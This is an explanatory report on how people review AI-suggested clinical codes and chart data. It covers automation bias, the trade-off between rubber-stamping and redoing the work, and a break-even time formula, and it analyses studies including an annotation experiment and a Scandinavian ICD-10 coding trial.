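# Human review of AI-extracted clinical data: rubber-stamping, redoing the work, and how to measure both

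## What is being checked, by whom, and the two ways checking fails

Clinical coding means turning what clinicians write about a patient into codes from a fixed list. A doctor dictates a letter, and someone reads it, decides which diagnoses and procedures it records, and enters a code for each one. Software can now propose codes from the letter, and a person accepts, changes or rejects each one before it enters the record.

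That last step exists to catch the software's mistakes, and it can fail in two ways. The reviewer may approve the proposals without looking at the letter, so the mistakes enter the record as if a person had checked them. Or the reviewer may check so thoroughly that the software saves no time over coding the letter from scratch.

### One letter, from text to code

Two coding systems come up constantly. ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, sorts illnesses into categories so that hospitals and governments can count them. For example, I48 covers atrial fibrillation and flutter, however the doctor worded it. SNOMED CT is a much broader clinical vocabulary that covers symptoms, tests, organisms and medicines as well as diseases. Its international edition has 352,567 concepts, according to Glen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *A Comparative Study on Automatic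 Coding of Medical Letters with Explainability*. Each concept has a numeric identifier (56265001 is heart disease) and a place in a hierarchy from general to detailed.

In an invented example, a cardiologist writes to a patient's general practitioner. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a scan suggests she may have heart failure. Her mother had a stroke. Near the end of the letter, in a line about medicines, the cardiologist mentions that the patient still takes metformin for type 2 diabetes.

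The software first picks out phrases that name a condition, and then has to work out whether the patient has it, might have it, or only has a relative who had it. It maps the remaining phrases to codes. A suggestion is a code or value that the software proposes, and a coded entry is a fact that the record holds as a code. In this case, the software might show three suggestions, which are atrial fibrillation, heart failure and stroke. The reviewer should accept atrial fibrillation and reject stroke, which belongs to the mother. The reviewer should also reject heart failure, because the doctor called it only possible, and UK hospital coding rules let a coder enter a probable diagnosis but not a possible one. That mistake is hard to spot because many cardiology patients do have heart failure. The software also made no suggestion for the diabetes.

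Choosing a code can be hard even when nobody doubts the diagnosis. In *There Are Too Many, but Never Enough*, an interview study about coding depression, a general practitioner lists codes for anxiety with depression, recurrent depression and depressed mood, and complains that they are "never exactly right". A reviewer who sees a similar code may well accept it as close enough.

Reviewers differ from place to place. Larger NHS hospitals have coding departments, while in most smaller practices clinicians do their own coding, as Glen and colleagues describe. In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do it, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. Any of these reviewers can be wrong. In *Automated clinical coding*, Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) put the average accuracy of UK coding at around 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to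 98%. They also report that a coder in NHS Scotland gets through about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes.

Chart abstraction is closely related to coding. Someone reads a patient's record to fill in set fields in a database or disease registry, such as the date of diagnosis or the stage of a tumour. The answers are often dates and numbers, and the reader may have to go through years of notes, but review works the same way as in coding and fails in the same ways.

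A wrong entry tends to stay in use after people stop reading the letter it came from. The next doctor to open the record will probably read the list of coded problems and not the letter. General practices use codes to draw up invitations, so a patient whose diabetes was never coded may not be invited to eye screening. UK staff generally cannot delete an entry from the record and can only add another code to mark the condition as resolved. Scandinavian hospitals receive part of their funding based on the ICD-10 codes they report, and decision-makers use the same codes to measure the volume and quality of care. Researchers often use the number of patients with a disease's code as their count of patients with the disease.

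### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping means accepting suggestions without checking them against the source text, whatever the cause, which can be anything from boredom to an impossible daily target. The most studied cause is automation bias. *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on health care (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. An older definition by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka is more helpful here because it specifies what automation replaces. They describe automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which in a coding office means relying on the suggestion instead of reading the letter.

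The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, so the mother's stroke ends up in the daughter's record. In an omission error, the software misses an entry, such as the diabetes, and the reviewer also fails to add it.

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a thesis that includes the same review, Goddard (2012) found 74 relevant studies but could pool only four to estimate the size of the effect. Three were about reading electrocardiograms (heart tracings) and one was about nurses checking drug orders. Participants who saw erroneous computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the comparison groups. The pooled estimate is a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

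The comparison groups also got a lot wrong, so counting everyone who agreed with bad advice overstates the bias. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Goddard considers the clearest measure to be how often someone had the right answer, saw the advice, and switched to a wrong one. Four studies recorded this, and it happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Advice could still do more good than harm overall. In one of the four studies, doctors gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%.

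A code reviewer is arguably in a better position than a doctor interpreting a heart tracing, because the answer is in the letter, but how much that helps probably depends on how much work it takes to find. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output in each task. Many researchers had held that automation bias requires multitasking, as when a pilot or plant operator has too many dials to watch. The review found the bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnostic ones that were complex to verify. Confirming a code against a long discharge summary looks like that kind of task. The evidence is patchy, however, because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

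### Why curing one failure invites the other

Reviewers can avoid rubber-stamping by reading the source, but one who rereads the whole letter for every suggestion is about as safe and as slow as a coder working alone. Checking a suggestion by repeating the whole task is called redoing, and it saves little or no time. A reviewer who reads only the suggestion is very fast but catches only implausible errors, such as a pregnancy code on an elderly man, and will miss the heart failure in the cardiology letter.

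*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds this trade-off into a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to software. A little checking catches the conspicuous errors, but deeper checking requires increasingly laborious work, such as recomputing the answer independently. Goddard reports the same tension as a complaint from sceptics of decision support, who say that advice may be less useful if a doctor has to check it.

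Some evidence suggests that software leads people to check less, even when their instructions encourage checking. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe in a simulated system, sometimes with automatic safety alerts and sometimes without. They told the students that the alerts could be wrong, showed them how to check in a built-in drug reference, and logged every visit to it. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 18% when they had correct alerts, and 27% when they had incorrect ones. Students who made errors had spent a smaller share of their time in the reference than students who avoided them.

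Even among students who opened the page that would have exposed a dangerous prescription, 35% missed the problem when they had no alerts and 46% missed it when the alerts were wrong. These were students with no time limit, so experienced staff in a busy clinic could do better or worse. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera still consider it impractical and undesirable for clinicians to verify everything. They want designers to make checking easier without adding to the workload, and they note that earlier attempts to prompt users to verify did not eliminate the bias.

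### The break-even condition

How much checking can a service afford? Write T_do for the average time it takes to do an item unaided, T_check for the average time to review a suggestion, and T_fix for the average extra time to put right a suggestion that the reviewer changes or rejects. The correction rate, c, is the share of suggestions that reviewers change or reject. Every suggestion costs a check, and a fraction c of them also cost a fix. So the software saves time only if

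**T_check + c × T_fix < T_do**

Checking and correcting together must take less time than doing the task unaided, and all the times must cover the same unit of work. A letter with five suggestions needs five checks. Comparing the time for one check with the time to code the whole letter would understate the checking time fivefold and make the software look better than it is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A clerk has 100 letters to code, each with one diagnosis. Software suggests a code for each letter and gets 20 wrong. Coding a letter unaided takes the clerk 4 minutes, and fixing a wrong suggestion takes 3. Assume the clerk never rejects a correct suggestion.

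| How the clerk checks | T_check (min) | Wrong suggestions caught | T_check + c × T_fix (min) | Time saved per letter (min) | Wrong codes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the suggested code | 0.2 | 4 of 20 | 0.2 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.32 | 3.68 | 16 |
| Reads the passage behind it | 1.5 | 15 of 20 | 1.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.95 | 2.05 | 5 |
| Rereads the whole letter | 3.5 | 19 of 20 | 3.5 + 0.19 × 3 = 4.07 | −0.07 | 1 |

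The clerk who barely looks does best on time, by a wide margin. This is a real weakness of the condition, which measures only time and not errors. A low correction rate, c, helps to satisfy it, but c depends on both how often the software is wrong and what share of its errors the clerk notices, so it can be low because the software is good or because the clerk is inattentive. A service that fails the test is wasting its reviewers' time, but passing is no evidence that anyone is checking.

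Rearranging the condition shows that the clerk breaks even at a correction rate of (T_do − T_check) / T_fix. This limit depends heavily on T_check. In the example, the clerk could correct 83% of the suggestions before losing time if each check took 1.5 minutes, but only 17% if each took 3.5 minutes.

The average discharge summary in a widely used American set of intensive-care records is about 1,500 words long, based on counts in Glen and colleagues. Reading that at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes about six minutes, and a Scottish coder finishes a whole case in seven or eight. This is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different countries and coders surely skim. But it suggests that a rule of "always read the full document" could use up most of the time saved before anyone has corrected anything.

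The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *GDPval* (2025), a study of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time saved when an expert tries the model, reviews its output, and does the task themselves if the output is unsatisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworks those figures. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft (the review time is that of GDPval's graders, standing in for reviewers). Review alone takes 27% of the unaided time, so even an instant model whose drafts never needed fixing could make the work at most about 3.7 times faster. Graders rated drafts from GPT-5 (2025) as better than the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the whole task for the rest, the work goes 1.12 times faster; if fixing those drafts takes no time, it goes 3.56 times faster. The difference comes entirely from T_fix, the time spent fixing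 a draft, which GDPval assumes rather than measures. GDPval also assumes that the review is perfect.

### Why a missing code is harder to notice than a wrong one

A wrong code is easier to catch than a missing one because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. The clerk can check a suggested stroke code by finding the one place where the letter mentions a stroke and seeing who had it, but has to read the whole letter to discover that diabetes is missing from the list. Longer lists also look more complete. The American discharge summaries average about 16 codes each, and a reviewer who sees 14 sensible diagnoses has no particular reason to suspect that two are missing.

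Something like this happened in the prescribing experiment. When an alert correctly flagged the dangerous drug, students opened that drug's reference page about as often as they did with no alerts. When the system failed to flag it, significantly fewer of them did. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

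Omissions do not always outnumber commissions. Of the aviation experiments Goddard reviewed, two found more commission errors, while a third found omission errors at a rate of 55% and no commission errors. Coders also leave things out when they work alone. Dong, Falis and colleagues report that coders in Scotland under-record around 20% of common conditions, although coding accuracy there is otherwise very high. The reviewer may therefore be prone to omissions, just as the software is.

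Omissions are also hard to account for in the break-even calculation. The correction rate covers only suggestions that the reviewer changes or rejects, so it excludes entries that nobody suggested. The time spent finding and adding those entries has to go into T_check, which the software needs to keep low. Omissions are somewhat easier to notice in chart abstraction, because its fields are fixed and the reviewer can see an empty one. That advantage disappears if the software fills the field with "none recorded", because the reviewer then sees an answer instead of a gap.

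## Eighteen clinicians labelling notes with machine suggestions

A reviewer who works from a list of suggestions may stop looking for anything missing from it. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, tested this by logging what people with medical training did as they labelled hospital notes with and without machine help. The suggestion software was weak by present standards because it used older search techniques rather than a language model. But the researchers controlled how often the suggestions were wrong and in what way, so the results are mainly evidence about reviewers.

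### The task and the people

Participants read sections of de-identified intensive-care notes and marked every clinical term they found, such as a disease, a test or a drug. They then labelled each term from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts, drawn from SNOMED CT and a list of drug names. The paper's example is "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". To label it, a reader has to know that "carbo" is the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, that "ia" means into an artery rather than into a joint, that "TNBC" is a type of breast cancer, and that "dc" means stopping the drug rather than sending the patient home.

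The task has two parts, finding the terms and choosing their labels, and software can help with either. A hospital coder does much the same with a letter.

Of the 18 participants, whom the paper calls clinicians, only four had finished medical school, and the other 14 were in their third or fourth year. They came from nine American institutions and earned $20 an hour. Each had a half-hour briefing and then practised on eight short passages with feedback. The practice suggestions were wrong about as often as the real ones would be, which gave participants a fair chance to learn how far to trust them. They spent four to five hours on the first stage of the study and about three on the second, long enough to get bored.

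### When the right label is missing from the list

In Stage 1, the software showed ten possible labels only after the participant highlighted a term. The participant could pick one or search the whole vocabulary. Levy and colleagues randomly assigned five people to see no list, six to see the full list, and seven to see a list from which the researchers had deleted the correct label for a quarter of the less obvious terms (those whose wording did not directly match a name in the vocabulary). The correct label appeared 83% of the time in the full list and 73% in the cut one.

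Either list made people faster. The median time to label a term was 3 seconds with a list and 6 without. With a list, it was 2 seconds when the list contained a correct label and 10 when the software had failed to find one. Those hard terms also took 10 seconds without a list. People with the full list also marked more terms, 375 on average against 337. Levy and colleagues suspect this was because they were less tired.

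The table shows how often people went on to search the vocabulary and how many terms they both marked and labelled correctly. The recall figures are medians for the hard terms and averages for the last row.

| Kind of term | Searched, full list | Searched, cut list | Recall, no list | Recall, full list | Recall, cut list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label in both lists | 17% | 17% | no significant difference between groups | | |
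| Correct label in neither list (hard terms) | 85% | 82% | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Correct label deleted from the cut list only | 15% | 73% | 76% | 76% | 53% |

The results on the hard terms are fairly reassuring. Clinicians had learned where the software was poor, searched for themselves more than 80% of the time, and did about as well as those who had no list of suggestions that could mislead them.

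When the correct label had been deleted from the list of suggestions, participants' recall fell to 53%, below the 76% reached by people with no list. The software normally handled these terms well, and participants seem to have expected it to. They searched for a label 73% of the time, less often than they did for the hard terms. Skipping the search 27% of the time could explain about 20 of the 23 percentage points between the groups, if searching would have made these participants as accurate as people with no list.

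Some clinicians instead chose a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echo, when a search would have found "echocardiogram". Others recorded that no label existed, as one did for diastolic CHF, a form of heart failure. Better software would leave fewer gaps in its suggestions, but the result suggests that reviewers will be less prepared for the remaining gaps, because these will occur among terms they expect the software to get right.

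### Accepting labels that only sound right

In Stage 2 the software marked the terms too. When a note opened, some phrases were already boxed and labelled, and the participant could accept each label with one click, change it or delete it. This is much closer to reviewing suggested codes. The software made a suggestion wherever the text exactly matched a name in the vocabulary. This covered about 341 (76%) of the 449 terms in the reference standard, and participants had to find the other 108 or so themselves.

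Levy and colleagues reshuffled the participants into four groups. Three people got no pre-filled suggestions, four got the standard ones, five got the standard ones with a flag for high or low confidence, and five got the standard ones plus some boxes around phrases that should not be marked. These groups add up to 17, although the paper says the same 18 people took part. Everyone still had the list of ten labels from Stage 1.

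Participants accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. People without suggestions found and correctly labelled a median of 86% of the same terms, so the pre-filled labels prevented many ordinary slips.

When the software had marked the right phrase but given it the wrong label, the median participant accepted the label unchanged 17% of the time. These are commission errors. The suggested labels were correct 85% of the time according to the paper's methods section, but 81% according to its results. The median participant therefore accepted about nine of roughly 50 wrong labels if the first figure is right, or 11 of 65 if the second is.

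In one case, a patient had a persistent cough, and the software wrongly labelled "persistent" with the concept "persistence", which is defined as mental perseverance. Ten of the 14 or 15 participants who could have seen the suggestion accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure for widening a narrowed passage, for a patient with apical ballooning, in which the tip of the heart bulges. The screen showed that balloon dilatation was a procedure and not a problem. Each label also had a button that brought up its definition, but the participants who accepted these labels did not use it for either one. They apparently only compared the word in the note with the word in the label.

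They were somewhat worse at deleting boxes that should not have been there. The five people who saw the extra boxes kept 33% of them on average, and even the most careful kept 16%. Some of these boxes were plainly broken. One ran across a full stop, from the end of one sentence into the heading of the next, and two of the five kept it. Three of the five kept "of the superior segment branch". Nobody in the other groups marked any of the examples the paper lists, so the people who kept them probably didn't do so because they thought them correct.

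The paper reports 21 extra boxes in its methods and 32 in its results. The percentages, which describe five people in either case, probably use 32 as the total, because 5 out of 32 rounds to 16% and no whole number out of 21 does.

### Terms the software missed

The 108 or so terms without a suggestion are the test for omission errors. Clinicians with pre-filled suggestions marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions.

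That comparison is weaker than it looks, because only three people worked without suggestions, so their median is just the middle person's score. Comparing each person's results in Stage 2 with their own in Stage 1 is more reliable. Nobody had pre-filled suggestions in Stage 1, so Levy and colleagues could identify the terms the software would have missed and count how many each person had marked. Between the stages, people who still had no suggestions improved by 4% on average, while those who now had them got 12% worse. Only one person with suggestions improved. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and the first group's improvement makes it unlikely that the Stage 2 notes were harder.

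Compound terms, meaning phrases of several words, were affected most. Participants with suggestions marked 31% of the compound terms that the software had missed, compared with 64% for those without. For instance, everyone working without suggestions marked "decompensated CHF", but only half of those with suggestions did. One guess at the reason is that an exact-match system would readily box the familiar "CHF" inside that phrase, and a reader who sees the box may feel that the phrase has already been dealt with.

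None of this shows up in the overall score. People with suggestions had slightly higher recall across all the terms, even though the suggestions made them less likely to find what the software had missed. As a rough estimate from the medians, they would have marked nearly all of the 341 suggested terms and 63 of the 108 the software missed, or about 400 in total. People without suggestions would have marked 89% of the same 341 terms and 74% of the other 108, or about 384.

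Whether that is a good trade depends on which terms are missed. One existing extraction system found and correctly labelled 48% of all terms but only 24% of procedures, whereas the human participants managed about 80% overall and 70% for procedures. Human readers added most where the software was weakest, and that contribution shrinks when they search less. Levy and colleagues also worry that if the labels are used for training, a model could learn that the terms it missed were not there.

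Software that summarises a whole record also tends to leave information out, which is the main problem with such summaries according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

### Seconds saved and seconds lost

Pre-filled suggestions saved less time than the participants thought. When the suggested label was right, participants chose a label about 30% faster, in a median of 5 seconds instead of 7. When the suggested label was wrong, they took 5 seconds longer than people labelling the term from scratch. They also spent about 5 seconds on each box that should not have been there.

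With these figures in the break-even condition, if a share p of the suggestions is right, each suggestion saves an average of 2p − 5(1 − p) seconds, which is positive only when p is above 5/7, or 71%. At the study's accuracy of 81% to 85%, each suggestion saves between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. Over 341 suggestions, that is about four to five and a half minutes, in a stage that took people about three hours. The extra wrong boxes would have used up two or three of those minutes.

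This is a rough sum, since it mixes medians with averages. It also covers only the time between selecting a term and choosing its label, not the time spent reading the note and finding the terms, where pre-filled boxes may save more. Screen recordings showed some of the fastest participants accepting suggestions in under a second each, going through all the boxes before skimming the rest of the text. Very fast participants tended to make more errors. The participant with the second-lowest rate of accepting wrong labels took almost twice the median time.

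### Flags, skill and what participants believed

The confidence flags showed reviewers which suggestions to doubt. The software marked about a third of its labels as low confidence. Of these, 70% were correct, compared with 90% of the high-confidence labels. The flags had no noticeable effect on how often people changed wrong labels, even the low-confidence ones. One participant admitted to not paying "too much attention to the symbols".

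This is weak evidence against flags in general. Only five people saw them, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The flags were also not very informative, because 70% of the labels they marked as low-confidence were correct. A flag that marked only labels with an even chance of being wrong might have got more attention.

Most participants accepted between 10% and 20% of wrong labels, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain this difference, since the person who accepted 8% had been below average for their group in Stage 1 and the person who accepted 58% had been above average. Stage 1 performance also did not predict how much less people searched once they had suggestions.

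But the participants were all at a similar point in their training, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of long experience. In mammography, experience seems to substantially reduce the harm from wrong suggestions but not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

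Participants apparently could not tell that they were searching less. In the exit survey, all of them said that the pre-filled suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated," but had marked 63% of such terms in Stage 1 and only 37% in Stage 2. Another, who said that the suggestions had freed up mental energy for the unmarked text, marked 63% and then 62%. Participants also praised time savings that the logs do not support. Reviewers who are asked whether they still read the whole letter will probably say, sincerely, that they do.

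No patient's record depended on the labels, and nobody faced consequences for a bad one, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. But they also had none of the interruptions or daily targets of a coding office, which would tend to make them more careful.

### Later studies with language models

Modern language models make far better suggestions than the software in this study, so the problems may have gone away. Later experiments have tested parts of the result, mostly outside medicine.

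The closest clinical test is a study of cancer patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 17 research staff read clinical notes and record whether such a reaction had occurred and how severe it was. Each person labelled some notes unaided and others with a language model's answers on screen. The median time per note, including reading, fell from 428 seconds to 242, a far bigger saving than Levy and colleagues found.

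The effect on quality is less clear. Staff agreed much more on severity, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) rising from a range of 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. Yet the overall accuracy of their grades did not change significantly. Of the 16 people whose scores Gallifant and colleagues could compare, eight got better with the model, six got worse and two stayed the same. A stricter measure, which counted only complete matches with the reference standard, improved, but the change was barely significant. People who agree much more without being clearly more accurate may well be adopting the model's answers. The model was good at detecting reactions but much less reliable at grading them, so following it on severity would produce roughly this pattern.

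Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, found no sign of such an effect at a hospital in Taiwan. Two pathologists filled in cancer registry fields from 893 reports using a model's draft, then repeated 196 of them without it. Agreement barely changed, and Chow and colleagues concluded that the draft had not systematically biased the pathologists towards its answers. This is a counterexample from work much like chart abstraction, but the pathologists co-wrote the paper and knew exactly what they were testing, and stable agreement does not show how many wrong values they accepted. Pathology reports also tend to state their findings outright, so a draft is less likely to sway someone reading them than someone grading a drug reaction from a narrative note.

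Suggestions can strongly influence labels that depend on judgement. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators sorted transcripts by topic. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave 410 crowdworkers a similar task, tagging quotes from community conversations about matters such as vaccination. Without suggestions, only 8% of GPT-4's tags were also chosen by all five people reading the quote. This rose to 38% when the tags were already highlighted on screen. When workers saw suggestions as text, one tag, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, went from 4 uses to 19, which would have changed how an analyst counting tags described the community.

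Workers in that experiment were also no faster with suggestions, though an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions may partly explain this. But they felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, so the gap between how reviewers feel and what they do extends beyond a few American medical students. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), a linguistic annotation project, likewise found little effect on annotation time, and its annotators reworked most of the software's output.

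These tasks have no single right answer, which makes it hard to say when following the model was a mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided that problem by asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The task closely resembles chart abstraction, though the reviewers were lay people. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and knew which were wrong. Workers caught 82% of errors that garbled a number and about 77% of those that took a real number from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules. The "persistence" label was accepted in a similar way, since the word matched and only the meaning was wrong.

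Beck and colleagues also asked half of the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer values and let more errors through, presumably because accepting was less effort. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also left more correct values alone. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who liked AI and automation missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also changed more values that were right. Levy and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so attitude is only a possible explanation for why one participant accepted 8% of wrong labels and another 58%.

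The finding that suggestions make people search less has the least later support, and one experiment is evidence against it. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked professional translators to mark errors in German translations, with or without GPT-4's guesses already highlighted. The researchers corrupted some of the sentences and made sure that GPT-4's highlights did not cover the damage. Translators with highlights marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators without them. If highlights stopped people from reading the rest of the sentence, translators with highlights should have marked the damage less often.

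The errors were obvious, however. One sentence about postponing a meeting ended in a remark about squirrels. The sentences averaged 18 words, so there was little text to search, whereas a long note with a missing diagnosis looks like ordinary text. The assisted translators also did worse on a second measure, scoring the corrupted version below the original 76% of the time, compared with 86% for translators without highlights. When GPT-4 highlighted nothing in an ordinary sentence, translators usually added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 had missed little, but translators who had stopped looking would also have added nothing. Their experiment probably shows that short texts and glaring errors protect against the problem, but people reviewing discharge summaries can't rely on either.

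### Keeping the reader's own search

Levy and colleagues suggest withholding the suggestions until one person has labelled the note unaided, then having a second person add anything the software found that the first missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, similarly shows annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. The output included some clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, which counted as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. A coding service that worked this way could make its records more complete but would not save any time, because someone would still have to label every note unaided.

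An easier option from the same paper is to mark the phrase but leave its label blank, so that the reviewer has to choose one. That might well have prevented the "persistence" error, because few people would choose a label meaning mental perseverance to describe a cough. It would not help with terms the software never marked.

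## A randomised trial of assisted ICD-10 coding in Norway and Sweden

Levy and colleagues timed only how long people took to choose each label, so their study doesn't show whether suggestions speed up the coding of a whole document. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (2025) reports a Norwegian trial that timed whole documents and whose participants had coded records before. The software it tested, Easy-ICD, seemed to save a lot of time on longer notes and none on shorter ones. This is plausible, but the trial can't establish it because of how the researchers divided the notes between people.

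### The coders, the notes and the tool

Fifteen people completed the trial, eight from Sweden and seven from Norway. They included nurses, physicians and coding experts, and 11 had more than five years of coding experience. The researchers had planned for up to 30 participants, but they struggled to recruit and then ran out of money. Some coders apparently worried that such software would take their jobs, or that the trial would assess their performance. Those who signed up were offered two cinema tickets each. They were probably keener on new technology than most.

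Each person coded 20 discharge summaries in Swedish from a gastrointestinal department. The ten long notes averaged 307 words and the ten short ones 166, so even the long ones were about a fifth of the length of the American summaries described earlier. Chomutare's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI*, had set the boundary between short and long at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). By that rule, many of the long notes might have counted as short.

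With Easy-ICD switched on, the screen showed five to seven suggested codes for each note. Five came from an older kind of language model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, trained on Swedish patient records. The others came from a program that looks for close spelling matches between the note and the official code descriptions. The screen also coloured parts of the note to explain the suggestions. The coder chose one or more of the suggested codes or searched for a different one. Without Easy-ICD, coders had the same layout and code search but no suggestions.

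The trial's website assigned people alternately to two groups. Group 1 coded the long notes unaided and then the short notes with Easy-ICD, while Group 2 coded the long notes with Easy-ICD and then the short notes unaided. The website timed each note by button presses, mainly of the "Next" button, so the recorded time includes reading, searching and choosing. This measure suits the break-even condition well because it covers the same work with and without the software.

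| Group | Long notes (first half) | Short notes (second half) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: nine people, six of them Norwegian | Unaided: median 270 seconds, 56 of 90 correct | Easy-ICD: median 119 seconds, 63 of 90 correct |
| Group 2: six people, one of them Norwegian | Easy-ICD: median 121.5 seconds, 40 of 60 correct | Unaided: median 101.5 seconds, 36 of 60 correct |

On long notes, the median difference was 123 seconds in favour of Easy-ICD (95% confidence interval 81 to 164). The researchers call this a 46% reduction, relative to the unaided median of 270 seconds. However, the two medians in the table differ by 148.5 seconds, or 55%. The 123-second figure is probably the median of all pairwise differences between unaided and assisted times, which statistical software commonly reports with the test they used.

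On short notes, people using Easy-ICD were 11 seconds slower, but the difference was not significant (the interval ran from 34 seconds slower to 8 seconds faster).

The researchers also give overall averages of 243 seconds per note without the software and 147 with it. These averages exaggerate the saving because Group 1 was larger, so long notes made up 60% of the unaided work but 40% of the assisted work.

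### Why a short note might save nothing

The break-even condition is hard to meet on short notes because they are quick to code unaided. At 240 words a minute, a coder can read 166 words in about 42 seconds. The median unaided time was about 102 seconds, which leaves roughly a minute for finding and entering the codes.

If a coder spends ten seconds (an invented figure) comparing each of six suggestions with the note, checking them also takes a minute. At best, the software then saves no time, and the coder loses time whenever none of the six fits and they have to search anyway. A long note takes about 77 seconds to read, which leaves more than three minutes of the unaided time for finding codes. If a minute of checking could replace all of that searching, the software would save a little over two minutes, which is close to what the trial found.

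Note length alone is not enough for this explanation, though. If coders read the whole note with or without assistance, the reading time appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out. Assistance then saves more time on longer notes only if their codes take longer to find, perhaps because the notes mention more possible diagnoses.

The other possibility is that coders with suggestions read less of the note, for example only the coloured parts. That would save more time on long notes, but coders could miss any diagnosis that isn't on the list. The median assisted time on long notes was enough to read all 307 words with about 45 seconds left, so the times neither show that coders skipped text nor rule it out.

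The researchers chose word count as a simple, objective measure and argued that it kept case difficulty out of the comparison. It probably doesn't, since complicated patients tend to have longer notes.

### Different people coded with and without the tool

*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes how each participant in a crossover trial serves as their own control by working under both conditions. A naturally fast coder is fast with or without the software, so differences in personal speed cancel out. But in the Easy-ICD trial, all the long notes came in the first half and all the short ones in the second, so nobody coded notes of the same length both with and without the software. The comparison at each length is therefore between nine people and six others.

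The groups also differed in ways that could affect speed. Most of Group 1 was Norwegian, and the notes were in Swedish. Norwegians can usually understand Swedish, but they may well read it more slowly than Swedes, especially when it is full of clinical shorthand. Group 2 was also slightly more experienced. Five of its six members had coded for more than five years, compared with six of nine in Group 1. Group 2 had the lower median time in both halves, first with Easy-ICD and then without it.

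The medians in the table match what we would expect if Group 2 needed 38% less time than Group 1 on any note with the same tools, and Easy-ICD cut anyone's time by 27%, whatever the note's length. On long notes, Group 2 was the faster group and also had the software, so it should have taken 0.62 × 0.73, or about 45%, of Group 1's time. On short notes, Group 1 had the software, so it should have taken 0.73 / 0.62 of Group 2's time, or about 17% longer.

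The match means that the results fit a tool that helps equally with short and long notes about as well as they fit one that helps only with long notes. It isn't evidence that the tool did help equally, because two freely chosen percentages can always reproduce two ratios.

The protocol had planned paired tests, which compare each person's results in the two halves. The researchers dropped them because they judged that the halves differed too much in difficulty. A standard crossover analysis can account for this difference, because both groups moved from long notes to short ones and the change in difficulty cancels out. When the groups moved to short notes, Group 1 gained the software and its median fell by 56%, while Group 2 lost the software and its median fell by 16%. Together these imply an average saving of about 27% across the two lengths, which is the figure given above.

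That estimate is rough because it uses group medians rather than individual times, and it has no confidence interval. It assumes that Group 2 was faster by the same proportion on short and long notes, which might not hold if the difference came from reading Swedish. It also assumes that nothing carried over from the first half. Group 2 had just seen ten lists of suggested codes, and remembering some of them could have sped up its unaided work and hidden part of the time saved on short notes.

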